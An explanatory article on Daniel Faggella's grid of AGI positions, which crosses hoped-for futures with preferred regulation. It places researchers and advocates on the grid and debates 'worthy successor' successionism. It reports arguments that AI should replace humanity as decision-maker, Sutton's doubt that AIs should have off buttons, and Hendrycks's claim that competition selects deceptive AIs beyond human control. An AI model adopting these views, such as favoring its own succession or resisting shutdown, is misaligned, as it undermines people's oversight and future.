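# Daniel Faggella's Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix: a map of positions on AGI

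## What is the matrix, and how does it work?

The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, or ITPM, is a three-by-three grid of positions on the future of artificial intelligence. Its columns stand for the long-run futures people hope for as AI grows more powerful, from a world that stays human to one of minds far beyond ours. Its rows stand for the ways people want to get there, from strict regulation to none. Daniel Faggella, an American market researcher and podcast host, devised the grid and was presenting it by early 2024.

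Faggella came to the subject from business. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*, he founded the research firm Emerj in 2012 under the name TechEmergence, was its chief executive from 2018 to 2025, and now advises it. Emerj studies where large companies get a return on AI. The Trajectory, a podcast and newsletter he started in April 2024, covers who holds power over the most advanced AI and what should come after humanity. It had reached 53 episodes by the 26th interview in its longest series, "Worthy Successor". Faggella uses that term for an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer it, not humanity, to decide the future of life.

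Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. Popular debate about AGI tends to place people on a single line between accelerationists, who want developers to build AI quickly and with few restrictions, and those whom accelerationists call doomers. Many of these so-called doomers are safety advocates who want governments and companies to slow, regulate or coordinate AI development to prevent a catastrophe. Faggella told the technology podcaster John Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, that this single line misrepresents the range of opinion and turns an open discussion into us against them.

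The difficulty is clear with successionists, who think it would be good for AI to take over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Some want this to happen soon, while others would gladly wait decades to get the handover right. The single line places these patient successionists beside people who regard any handover as the worst thing that could happen.

### The two axes and the nine cells

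The end-state axis runs across the top of the grid, and *From AGI to BGI* (Wood and Angelica, 2024) gives its heading on Faggella's slide as "What you want". Column 1, Preservation, is for people who think nobody should create anything that comes close to going beyond humanity. They would rule out advanced brain implants as well as strong AI, and Faggella compares the laws they favour to those against human cloning. People in column 2, Progression, accept brain augmentation and even strong AI, but mostly as tools to help humans learn and explore the galaxy. Human identity, culture and values stay at the root of that future, although Faggella concedes that their existence is debatable.

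Column 3, Ascension, is for people who hope for a posthuman future with minds far beyond ours, whether they descend from us or we build them. Faggella explains this hope through evolution, which went from amino acids to complex cells to fish with legs to humans. A human experiences far more of the richness of life than an amino acid does. He says there is presumably as much richness above us as there is between the amino acid and us, so we should hope that intelligence keeps climbing.

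All three columns record what people hope for, which can differ greatly from what they expect. Someone who is sure that machines will take over, but dreads it, belongs in column 1. In the interview, Koetsier objected that AI was already out in the world, much of it open source, and that nobody could now control it. His objection was about whether anyone can reach the top-left corner of the grid, not about where he would like to end up. He admitted that he did not know where he would land.

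The method axis runs down the side under the heading "How you get it". Row A, Controlled, means very tight national and international regulation. Faggella says this doesn't have to mean authoritarian rule, though he names authoritarianism as its risk. Row B, Collaborative, roughly resembles the international order when he was speaking, with treaties between nations and bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD trying to coordinate. Row C, Open, means no regulation. Anyone may build any kind of AI or brain implant and release it as open source, on the view that governments can only make things worse.

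Faggella defines the steps on each axis and leaves the cells to follow from them. Crossing his definitions gives nine positions:

| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A. Controlled** | A1: strict law everywhere forbids any mind beyond the human | A2: strict law allows strong AI and enhancement only as tools for humans | A3: posthuman minds are the goal, under tight official control |
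| **B. Collaborative** | B1: nations agree by treaty to stop short of anything beyond the human | B2: nations coordinate so that AI serves a future with humans at its core | B3: nations coordinate on the way to posthuman minds |
| **C. Open** | C1: nobody should go beyond the human, but no law prevents it | C2: anyone may build AI and enhancements, in the hope that humans stay at the centre | C3: anyone may build anything, and posthuman minds are welcome |

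C1 is an odd cell because it is hard to think of anyone who belongs in it. Faggella observes that preservationists drift towards control, because without a strong mechanism nobody can keep AI and brain implants from snowballing. By the same reasoning, a preservationist in C1 would have to trust every laboratory on Earth to hold back voluntarily.

The familiar dispute over AGI runs along the diagonal from A1 to C3. Koetsier nicknamed A1 "authoritarian conservative" and called C3 a mixture of accelerationist, transhumanist and libertarian. The grid therefore adds something only if a fair number of people hold positions off that diagonal. Faggella does, since he currently leans towards B3. He places the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio in B2, the diagonal's midpoint.

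A position can fall between cells. Faggella put the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the edge between A1 and A2, so he evidently treats the steps as points on a scale. He also does not want anyone to adopt a cell as a lifelong identity. He calls the matrix a "guide for conversation", and once people have chosen a spot, he wants to hear which beliefs about the world led them there. His example is open source, where people tend to call each other stupid for liking or disliking it and never discuss their reasons.

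### What the method axis measures

Faggella describes the three rows in terms of how much regulation there is and who coordinates it, and at the bottom he adds open source. Nothing in his account of the rows concerns how soon AGI arrives. They are easy to misread as a scale of speed, with the slowest at the top and the fastest at the bottom, because strict rules usually do slow things down.

Control, openness and speed are different things. Control is how much a government or an international body can forbid. Openness is about who can get hold of the technology, for instance whether a company publishes its model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it). Speed is how soon more powerful systems appear.

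In practice, how tightly AGI is controlled does not determine how fast or how openly it is developed. The Manhattan Project was under very tight state control but moved fast, and an AGI programme like it would belong in row A. A company in a country with no AI laws could keep its models entirely secret, so that nobody outside could inspect or copy its work. It would not fit well in row C, because Faggella combines the absence of regulation with the free release of technology there. The vertical axis is therefore best read as a scale of control, with openness mattering mostly at the border between B and C. Faggella says that Bengio naturally favours openness in technology but has moved up to coordination, because open release of very powerful systems could turn out badly.

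Faggella does discuss pace, but separately from the grid. He told Koetsier that he was not trying to rush to B3, and that it might make sense to spend a while in B2 first, since a reckless arms race would not automatically produce a worthy successor. If the columns show where a person wants humanity to end up, someone who eventually wants ascension belongs in column 3 from the start, however long they are willing to wait. When Faggella speaks of B2 now and B3 later, he is using the columns slightly differently, as stages to pass through.

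Faggella deliberately pays relatively little attention to pace. In *Introducing 'The Trajectory'*, he complains that two topics dominate the conversation about AI: whether to speed up or slow down, and how to make AI safe. He calls these "minor disagreements" compared with the question of what end people are developing AI for. A safety advocate who expects a rushed AGI to kill everyone would disagree that pace is minor. But Faggella's ranking explains why the matrix has an axis for the future a person wants and none for speed.

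### Two supporters of one treaty

An invented example shows what the second dimension adds. Ines and Karl both campaign for a treaty to slow the arrival of AGI. Under it, governments would cap for 25 years the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and an international agency would inspect data centres. If asked whether AI should go faster or slower, both would say "slower", by the same amount and by the same means.

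Ines wants humans to stay in charge permanently. She thinks nobody should ever build a mind that surpasses us, and she hopes the cap will be so normal after 25 years that governments renew it. Karl wants humanity to build a better successor. He supports the treaty because he thinks a rushed AGI would probably be a poor one, and he wants researchers to spend the 25 years working out what sort of mind would deserve to inherit the future.

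On a single line from fast to slow, Ines and Karl occupy the same point. On the grid they share a row, since a treaty with a joint agency is the kind of arrangement Faggella calls collaborative, but she is in B1 and he is in B3. (If the inspections were severe enough to count as tight control, both would move up to row A and the gap between them would stay the same.)

For most of the 25 years, that gap has no practical effect. Then the treaty comes up for renewal, and researchers report that they could now build a posthuman mind that is conscious, wise and kind. Karl votes to lift the cap because he was waiting for such a mind. Ines votes to extend it, and the more favorable the reports about the new mind are, the more alarmed she becomes. Someone who had classed them as allies because of their shared leaflets would not have predicted that they would vote differently.

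The line can also separate people who want the same outcome. Suppose that Lena wants the same successor as Karl but believes that any regulation only gets in the way. She opposes the treaty and belongs in C3. She and Karl are at opposite ends of the line, but they share a column on the grid. They disagree about whether an unregulated race would produce a mind worth having, and evidence on that question might move one of them.

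The grid has no axis for speed, so it doesn't distinguish people who disagree only about timing. A fourth campaigner who agrees with Karl about everything except the length of the cap, and thinks two years would be enough, also falls in B3.

### From a talk in Panama to a podcast

Faggella presented the matrix on 27 February 2024, the opening day of the Beneficial AGI Summit (BGI24) in Panama City. The lead organiser was Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who heads the company SingularityNET. According to the summit's *Agenda*, Faggella had fifteen minutes in the afternoon for "Posthumanism and AGI: Exploring the Intelligence-trajectory Political Matrix". The organisers counted 175 people attending in person and another 970 online.

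Faggella also raises the questions behind the matrix's two axes in an essay for Emerj on the international governance of AI. He says that humanity has to decide what it should turn itself into, and has to decide together how to get there without violent conflict.

The matrix spread quickly after Panama, at least among futurists. Wood and Angelica described it on 4 March as provocative and listed the labels on both axes. Eleven days later, London Futurists released an interview with Faggella, *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024). The hosts, Calum Chace and David Wood, explained the two dimensions as the end goal people desire and the kind of methods they want to use. They added that anyone who sees only accelerationists and doomers is missing a much wider set of options. Wood had also reported on the talk, so the two accounts are not independent,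 but they agree with the explanation Faggella gave Koetsier after the meeting.

The Trajectory then took up the same theme in its first interviews, a five-part series on "AGI Destinations" that opened with Bengio. Faggella presented the series as a discussion of the futures that humanity might or might not want to strive towards. The show notes direct listeners to the matrix and to one other essay, Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*. That essay starts with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty and hunger. It accepts that people can agree on these goals but argues that they don't help in deciding which long-run futures to move towards.

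### The political singularity

Faggella expects a "political singularity", which London Futurists summarise as the moment when the general public realises that the most important political question is now whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, under what conditions. The phrase plays on the technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence quickly surpasses human understanding. Faggella's version is a shift in public opinion, so it could in principle come well before any such machine exists.

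The two halves of that question correspond to the two axes. Whether to build such an AI at all depends largely on the future a person wants, while the conditions for building it are a matter of method. The most obvious reason to call the matrix political is that people who want different futures have to live under the same rules. A treaty or a ban binds those who voted against it, and everyone has to live with a posthuman mind once someone has built it. Existing parties did not form around this question. The grid gives people a way to state a position on it, much as the political compass does with its separate axes for economics and personal liberty.

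Faggella also uses "political" in the sense of power politics. He describes the subject of The Trajectory as the realpolitik of AGI, and he begins with the people who hold power and their incentives. He has little patience for moralising, whether from startup founders who call every regulation anti-capitalist or from policymakers who go on about the evils of AI. He thinks such moralising lets people avoid saying what they ultimately want.

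When Faggella spoke to Koetsier, he did not think the political singularity had arrived. He had interviewed close to a thousand people about AI, many of them executives and technical leaders at very large companies, and most would not engage with the idea of anything posthuman. They expected their children to still be enjoying the family lake house in 20 years. He said some of them really thought it was science fiction, but he suspected that others found the prospect too uncomfortable to consider. ChatGPT had made some impression, but he thought it would take a much bigger shock to make people face the prospect. Until that happens, the grid covers only a small part of the public, because a person who has never considered a posthuman future doesn't fit in any of its columns. Faggella said he generally has to wait until people have started to take AGI seriously before he can place them.

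## How does the matrix separate safety advocates from accelerationists?

The matrix separates safety advocates from accelerationists mainly by row. Accelerationists belong in row C, and safety advocates in A or B. The columns do not divide the two camps, because people who want strict rules for AGI and people who want none both disagree among themselves about whether humans should stay at the centre of the long-run future.

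Eight interviews from The Trajectory help show how the matrix separates the two groups. Five are from the "AGI Destinations" series of March to June 2024, and three are from a later series on AGI governance. Only Bengio's cell below comes from Faggella. The rest are inferences from the guests' public arguments. Some are partial because it is usually easier to tell what rules a person wants than what they hope for in the very long run.

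| Guest | Theme of the interview | Cell | Who placed the guest there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | Nobody should rush to AGI yet | B2 | Faggella |
| Jaan Tallinn | Pause before building AGI | Row B, column uncertain | Inference |
| Ben Goertzel | Regulation may do more harm than good | C3 | Inference |
| Dileep George | Strong AI should remain a tool | Column 2, row uncertain | Inference |
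| Dan Hendrycks | Avoid an arms race | B2 | Inference |
| Andrea Miotti | Humans should come first | A2 | Inference |
| Connor Leahy | Stop the race to AGI | Row A, column uncertain | Inference |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Augmenting humans is the safer path | A3, with reservations | Inference |

### Bengio and George

Faggella gave Koetsier several reasons for putting Bengio "pretty squarely" in B2. Bengio thinks we cannot assume that the first system to come out of an arms race will be a great flowering of value. He wants people to show sympathy for existing humans and other life, and to keep a core of human values. But he is open to an eventual ascension if it comes much more gradually, because he regards humans as part of nature.

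That last point makes B2 debatable. If the columns record the future a person ultimately hopes for, some of Bengio's views would place him closer to B3. Faggella's placement still seems reasonable, because a person can be open to a posthuman future without hoping for one. Bengio's openness also has limits. In a 2024 interview on Obsolete, a newsletter and podcast about AI, he argued that governments should criminalise the AI aspirations of Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly sees digital minds as the next step in evolution.

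Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who had earlier co-founded the AI company Vicarious, states his position in the title of his episode, *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor* (2024). That position matches Faggella's definition of column 2 almost word for word, but it does not specify a method. Someone could try to keep AI a tool through strict licensing (A2) or treaties (B2), or by trusting developers to build only tools (C2).

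On a line from fast to slow, Bengio is a leading voice for slowing down, and George, who works at a company trying to build AGI, is probably closer to the middle. On the end-state axis, George may be the more conservative of the two, because he rejects a successor while Bengio can imagine one eventually. The person who is more cautious about speed may therefore be less attached to a human future.

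George and Bengio may also differ over what would count as success. An extremely capable AI that reliably followed instructions would be roughly what George asked for, but Bengio would also want to know who was giving the instructions. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that he wanted to keep his own research from becoming "a tool of domination".

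LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, does that research. It is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own. By January 2026 this work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". In April he recorded a long interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). Critics say the plan might be less technically solid in practice. They also say the most advanced AI is improving so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

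None of this clearly moves Bengio out of B2. He is more confident that safe superintelligence is possible, which is a change in what he expects. He still thinks a technical solution isn't enough without governance, so he remains in row B. An AI that explains and predicts but has no goals is also much closer to a tool than to a successor.

Bengio had changed his mind far more before the matrix existed. Faggella polled 30 or 40 researchers about AI risk eight or nine years before he spoke to Koetsier. At that time Bengio did not think the risk was worth considering even on a scale of a hundred years, so Faggella could not have placed him on the grid. Bengio later explained to Faggella that the systems he worked on were so stupid that he could not picture them taking off, and that he had resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity.

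### A pause and an arms race

Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer of Skype and Kazaa, has long funded work on AI safety. Faggella titled his April 2024 episode with Tallinn "The Case for a Pause Before We Birth AGI". Tallinn had already signed the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, which asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. Around that time, he told The Cognitive Revolution in an interview titled *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that laboratories often discussed the need to coordinate and be careful, but always left out "when". A laboratory that promises to slow down at some unspecified point can continue indefinitely without breaking its promise.

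This puts Tallinn in row B if laboratories or governments agree to the pause, and nearer to row A if governments enforce it strictly. His column is harder to infer. Calling for a pause before AGI implies that AGI may come later, which makes column 1 unlikely, but a person could want the time to build either better tools or a better successor. A signature on the 2023 letter doesn't by itself show what the signer wanted the pause for.

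Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. He recorded *Avoiding an AGI Arms Race* with Faggella in October 2023, and it was released eight months later. The show notes link to his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where he argues that competitive pressure will push companies and armies to adopt whichever AIs are best at gaining influence and automating human work. He argues that over time this selects for selfish and deceptive systems, and that people could lose control of their future.

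Faggella and Hendrycks both reason from evolution and expect strong pressure towards minds that outcompete humans. Faggella hopes that evolution continues beyond us. Hendrycks thinks that, if uncontrolled, it would favour whatever competes best, with no guarantee that the result would be good for us or good in itself. He wants to resist that pressure, so the natural inference is that he belongs in B2 in the 2024 series.

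His newer proposal is harder to fit into one row of the matrix. In 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's chief executive Alexandr Wang. Its central idea is the subject of Wright's interview with Hendrycks, *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt. The name echoes the Cold War nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

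Deterrence of this kind can restrain a race without a treaty or a regulator. Row B is the closest fit because the restraint operates between nations, but Faggella describes that row in terms of agreements, whereas these states rely on threats. Row C is ruled out because Hendrycks favours fairly ordinary law at home. In a Lawfare podcast interview, he told Frazier that tort law (the rules on who pays for harm) would restrict AI models somewhat more than at present, which he called "totally reasonable".

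### Two kinds of accelerationist

Ben Goertzel, whom Faggella interviewed in *Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good* (2024), is the clearest accelerationist in the 2024 series. In *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (2023), Goertzel rejected the Future of Life Institute's letter, which he thought gave too much weight to AI's risks and too little to its benefits. He wanted people to open up AI development instead of stopping it.

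Much of Goertzel's case concerns ownership. *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, an interview in which he and Koetsier discuss decentralised AI, compares it with the evolution of the internet. Many parties would run parts of the system, and no single company or government would own it. Goertzel's company SingularityNET is trying to build such a network. On this view, strict regulation could do harm even if well intended, because large companies and states can comply with complicated rules more easily than small, open projects can. Those companies and states would then control AGI, which is the outcome Goertzel least wants.

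He is also optimistic about the technology. In a debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he defended decentralised acceleration and explained why he expects superintelligence to benefit humanity. He still held this position in March 2026, when he told Faggella that cooperating AGIs of many kinds may outcompete centralised, adversarial ones.

The dispute between Goertzel and the safety advocates is largely about where the danger comes from. Spreading AGI widely makes sense if the main danger is an owner who uses it against everyone else, since nobody then has a monopoly. But if the main danger is the AI itself, a decentralised network could be the worst design, because nobody has the authority to shut it down. Bengio takes both dangers seriously, which helps explain his mixed view of openness.

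Goertzel plainly hopes for a posthuman future, and Faggella often recommends Goertzel's book *A Cosmist Manifesto* as a relatively frank account of such futures. Goertzel expects people to merge with technology and welcomes minds far beyond ours, though he thinks some people will choose to remain human. He also dislikes regulation, so C3 is a fairly safe inference, and few others on the list are as easy to place on both axes.

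Other opponents of AI regulation want a much more familiar future. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued in 2023 that slowing AI down would cause deaths, describes AI as a technology that people own and control like any other. He looks forward to a tutor for every child and faster economic growth. These views suggest a position at C2. A single line from accelerationists to doomers would put him beside Goertzel, since both could oppose the same bill.

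Andreessen and Goertzel would probably disagree about a different bill, one requiring every AI, however intelligent, to remain someone's property and obey its owner. Andreessen might dislike the administrative burden, but the principle is close to his own description of AI. Goertzel would object to the principle because it would permanently subordinate the minds he hopes will go beyond us.

Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's head of research and strategy, holds a milder view that also fits poorly with the usual picture of an accelerationist. His episode of The Trajectory is titled "Co-Evolution with AI: Industry First, Regulators Later". That order still leaves regulators a role. He probably belongs between rows B and C, with humans still part of the future he wants.

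### Miotti and Leahy

Faggella's governance series included three guests who would go much further than a pause. He released his interview with Andrea Miotti, "A Human-First AI Future", on 27 December 2024. Connor Leahy's "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race" followed on 10 January 2025, and Yudkowsky's episode came out two weeks later.

Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. In 2024, he and his colleagues wrote a plan that proposed a 20-year prohibition followed by a system of international oversight. Once that system was stable, people would build transformative AI under human control. The prohibition is strict enough for row A. Column 2 is a more likely placement than column 1, because the last stage of the plan shows that Miotti eventually wants very capable AI, as long as it serves people.

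Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, supports much of this programme and also seems to belong in row A. His column is less certain, because someone who wants to stop a race to AGI could want humans to remain as they are or could want a much slower and wiser route to something greater.

Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour also complained in 2023 that many people who worry about AI would privately like AGI progress to stop, but campaign for something milder because they think a halt is infeasible, and keep quiet about what they really want. Leahy and Alfour call this lying when it predictably leaves the public with false beliefs. If they are right about how common it is, some people who appear to belong in row B really want row A, and an observer who relies on public statements will place them too low on the grid.

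### Does Yudkowsky fit one cell?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI worldwide. He restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay written after a 12-week course on AI safety, groups him with ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute. The essay says they all ask whether people should refrain from building AGI until they are far more confident that it is safe, which is a fair description of their method.

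But Yudkowsky, whom Faggella interviewed in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway* (2025), also wants to make people smarter. The reasoning is that today's researchers are not good enough to make a superintelligence safe, but a much more intelligent later generation might be. Enhancement also appeals to some people as an alternative to AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* argues that germline engineering, which changes genes that children inherit, could produce many human geniuses, and that this would be much safer than building an alien genius and bring most of the benefits.

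The two halves of this programme depend on each other. The same commenter thinks germline engineering could help only after decades, since the children have to grow up first. A six-month pause in AI would therefore be useless. The halt has to last about a generation, which gives someone who hopes for enhanced humans a good reason to want very strict control of AI.

Yudkowsky probably belongs in column 3, even though his AI policy looks like A1. Column 1 is for preservationists, who also oppose radical enhancement. Column 2 would fit him if he wanted enhancement only as a way to produce better safety researchers. But he has long called himself a transhumanist, and has argued that if it is good to protect a child's intelligence from lead poisoning, it is also good to raise another child's intelligence above its present level. That argument sets no obvious limit on enhancement.

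Yudkowsky's pessimism shouldn't affect his placement in the matrix, because the columns record hopes. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, the host Ryan Sean Adams asks him about a remark from his institute that its staff have given up hope, "but not the fight". They later discuss what a distant future would look like if humanity survived.

The row is harder to assign than the column. Faggella puts AI and brain implants on the same method axis, so a person who wants to ban one and encourage the other doesn't fit in a single row. Yudkowsky is in row A for AI, but his case against AI gives him no reason to want equally tight control over human enhancement. A3 is a good label for his position if it refers only to AI, but showing his whole programme would require a second mark lower in the same column.

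Faggella's account of Roman Yampolskiy, whom he put on the border of A1 and A2, shows why the column still matters. Yampolskiy also believes that humanity needs stringent control over AI to avoid destruction. But Faggella says Yampolskiy gives no weight to posthuman value, however rich a posthuman mind's experience, and that for him, as a father of several children, value continues through his own consciousness and his family line. Better safety research could therefore remove Yudkowsky's main objection to a mind far beyond ours without giving Yampolskiy any reason to want one.

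## Where do successionists, and Faggella himself, fall?

Successionists belong in column 3 because they hope for minds far beyond ours. They fall in different rows because they disagree about how carefully people should create them. Faggella puts himself in B3. Column 3 also includes people who are not successionists, such as those who want humans to become posthuman themselves.

### The worthy successor argument

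Faggella's case for a successor runs roughly as follows:

1. What ultimately matters is consciousness and the value it makes possible, whichever species has it.
2. Evolution has produced richer and richer minds, and nothing suggests that it reached its peak with us.
3. An AI could therefore carry consciousness much further than we can, and have experiences better than any we can imagine.
4. If we could build such an AI, we should prefer that it, and not humanity, decide the future of life.
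5. Many powerful AIs would not qualify, so people should work out what makes a successor worthy before they build one.

According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella told a New York audience that consciousness is a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe. He described humanity as the torch that carries it at present, and said it may not be the best one. He therefore thinks permanent human rule is the wrong aim, and said it would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes a blunter remark to the Wall Street Journal, in which he used an expletive before "opposable thumbs" in saying that they will not be the eternal locus of moral value.

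Robert Wright's interview with Faggella, *AI After Us* (2026), has a segment on two traits of a worthy successor, which Faggella identifies in his essays as consciousness and autopoiesis. Biologists use "autopoiesis" for a living system's ability to produce and maintain itself. Faggella uses it more broadly, for a mind's ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls the whole range of such powers "potentia", a term he takes from the philosopher Spinoza.

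Each trait rules out a different kind of successor. A superintelligence that felt nothing would put the flame out if it displaced us. A conscious machine that settled into one pleasant state forever would keep the flame alight but never spread it. Developers in a hurry would have little reason to check for either trait, which helps explain Faggella's distrust of an arms race.

Checking for consciousness would be hard even without the hurry, because scientists have no agreed test for it. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. So nobody can yet verify that an AI meets Faggella's first requirement, which is a strong reason for someone with his views to want a long delay.

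Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, rejects the first step of the argument. She says value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. Faggella could reply that a successor's experiences would be valuable to the successor. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why people should give up their own future for the successor's sake.

Futurism says successionists contradict themselves by treating humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that conscious beings have an important role in the universe. I don't think those beliefs conflict, since a person can hold that all conscious beings matter and that richer minds matter more.

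The fourth step is the weakest. Even if an AI's life were far better than ours, it would not follow that the AI should decide what happens to us. A genius may have a richer mental life than the neighbours, but we don't usually think this entitles the genius to govern them. Faggella answers that the gap between AI and humans would be much larger. He told Koetsier that we don't let goldfinches or roly-poly bugs set policy on criminal law or sewers because it would be very hard to run a society that way. But the comparison also gives humans reason to worry, since we would be in the goldfinch's position, and people rarely consider goldfinches when they plan sewers.

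### Why Faggella is in B3

Faggella belongs in column 3, since he told Koetsier that the "blooming of ascension" would be the great moral good. He also goes further than column 3 requires. Many people who hope for a posthuman future expect to take part in it, so Koetsier asked him whether he would upload his mind or have a brain implant. Faggella called merging with godlike intelligences "sparkling and lovely", but he doubts it is realistic. He thinks people are drawn to it because they want to believe they are special enough to contribute something to minds a billion times their superior.

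He does think that brain implants might help researchers build AGI, and perhaps ensure it is conscious. After that, he sees few ways for humans to stay relevant. The most he hopes for is charity from a superintelligence, which might upload individual people into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware. There they would experience a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time, until the AI found a more productive use for the hardware.

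Faggella's preference for coordination over a race puts him in row B, and Koetsier called him "pretty out there" but not an accelerationist. His episode list for *The Trajectory* fits this description, as it includes at least 11 interviews on AGI governance and five on relations between the United States and China.

Faggella is therefore a successionist, but he wants AI to take over only if it is worthy. If a laboratory built a superintelligence but didn't know whether it was conscious, his argument would give him reason to oppose handing the future over to it.

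B3's method is in tension with its goal, however. Row B gives nations a joint say over what anyone builds, and most of their citizens do not want a successor. According to Vox, the average person would probably find the idea repugnant. If governments negotiated a treaty on the long-run future now, they would probably choose something in column 1 or 2. Faggella's preferred method can lead to the future he wants only if a great many people change their minds.

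### Guests who disagree with him

Faggella began his "Worthy Successor" interviews in July 2024. The guests disagree about whether AI should take the lead, and those who welcome it disagree about how it should happen. Of the placements below, only Faggella's own was made by him.

| Person | Should AI take the lead? | Cell | Who chose the cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Faggella | Yes, if it is worthy | B3 | Faggella |
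| Richard Sutton | Yes | C3 | Inference |
| Ben Goertzel | Yes, with people free to merge with it | C3 | Inference |
| Martin Rees | Yes, if it is conscious | Column 3, row uncertain | Inference |
| Nick Bostrom | Perhaps, if it leaves room for humans | Column 3, row uncertain | Inference |
| Scott Aaronson | Only if it carries on human values | Between columns 2 and 3, row uncertain | Inference |

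Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training an AI through rewards), is the plainest successionist of the six. An excerpt from a Wall Street Journal article in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* has him comparing AIs to children. He asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When the reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". He also told an audience in Toronto that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

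Sutton differs from Faggella mainly over method. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton rejects centralised control based on fear and calls for "decentralized cooperation". He also regards AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe. His episode of The Trajectory, *Richard Sutton* (2024), is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Anyone who believes that will see little point in a treaty about which successor to build, so Sutton fits most naturally in C3.

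The comparison with children also explains why Sutton asks less of a successor than Faggella does. Good parents love a child however it turns out, whereas Faggella would want to inspect the successor first. But parents have some idea of what a child will become, and adults can restrain it while it grows up. Neither is true of a new kind of mind that quickly becomes more powerful than everyone around it.

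Goertzel shares Sutton's cell but pictures many AGIs, whereas Faggella tends to speak of one "great intelligence". In his March 2026 episode, "The Primordial Soup of AGI Minds", Goertzel predicts that cooperative AGIs may outcompete adversarial ones. If he is right, competition would do some of the selecting that Faggella wants people to do in advance. That would weaken the case for row B but not eliminate it, because a mind can cooperate well without being conscious.

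For the astronomer Martin Rees, consciousness seems to be the deciding question. Faggella's episode *Martin Rees* is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", and the show notes describe Rees's belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, intelligently designed form. This is close to Faggella's view of what the goal should be, but it doesn't show which rules Rees would want on the way there.

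The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the series with The Trajectory's *Nick Bostrom* (2024), subtitled "AGI That Saves Room for Us". He and Carl Shulman had already explored how such an arrangement might work in their paper "Sharing the World with Digital Minds". They consider digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Giving those minds everything would maximise total well-being, but giving them 99.99% would achieve almost as much and leave the rest for humans. The universe has so many resources that even a tiny share could support a very good human future.

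Bostrom and Shulman's proposal is a serious challenge to Faggella because it separates wanting minds far greater than ours to flourish from wanting humanity to bow out, which he usually takes together. He expects us to bow out because of what he predicts such minds will do with the resources, while the proposal depends on persuading or designing them to share.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is closer to column 2. Faggella subtitled his September 2024 episode *Scott Aaronson* "AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them". On this view, values can change a great deal and still be ours, much as present-day morality grew out of older and harsher codes. A good future is then one whose values descend from ours. Faggella cares more about how much value a successor creates, so he could welcome a mind whose values did not descend from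 ours at all.

### The symposia in San Francisco and New York

Faggella also brought together people who take these ideas seriously at a symposium on the "posthuman transition", held in June 2025 at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. WIRED covered it, and Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* summarises that report. Faggella said the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. He told WIRED he organised it because the big laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity, but their incentives keep them from talking about it.

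That complaint is too strong. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement in 2023 that named extinction as a risk from AI. But they seldom discussed in public whether a future without humans in charge could be good, which was the subject of Faggella's event.

The second symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Vox's reporter was allowed to attend on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She found employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there, along with people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Their attendance shows that influential people are interested in the subject, but it doesn't mean they agree with Faggella.

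Brad Carson clearly didn't. He is a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and he told the room, "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us." Faggella called Carson a brave man and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

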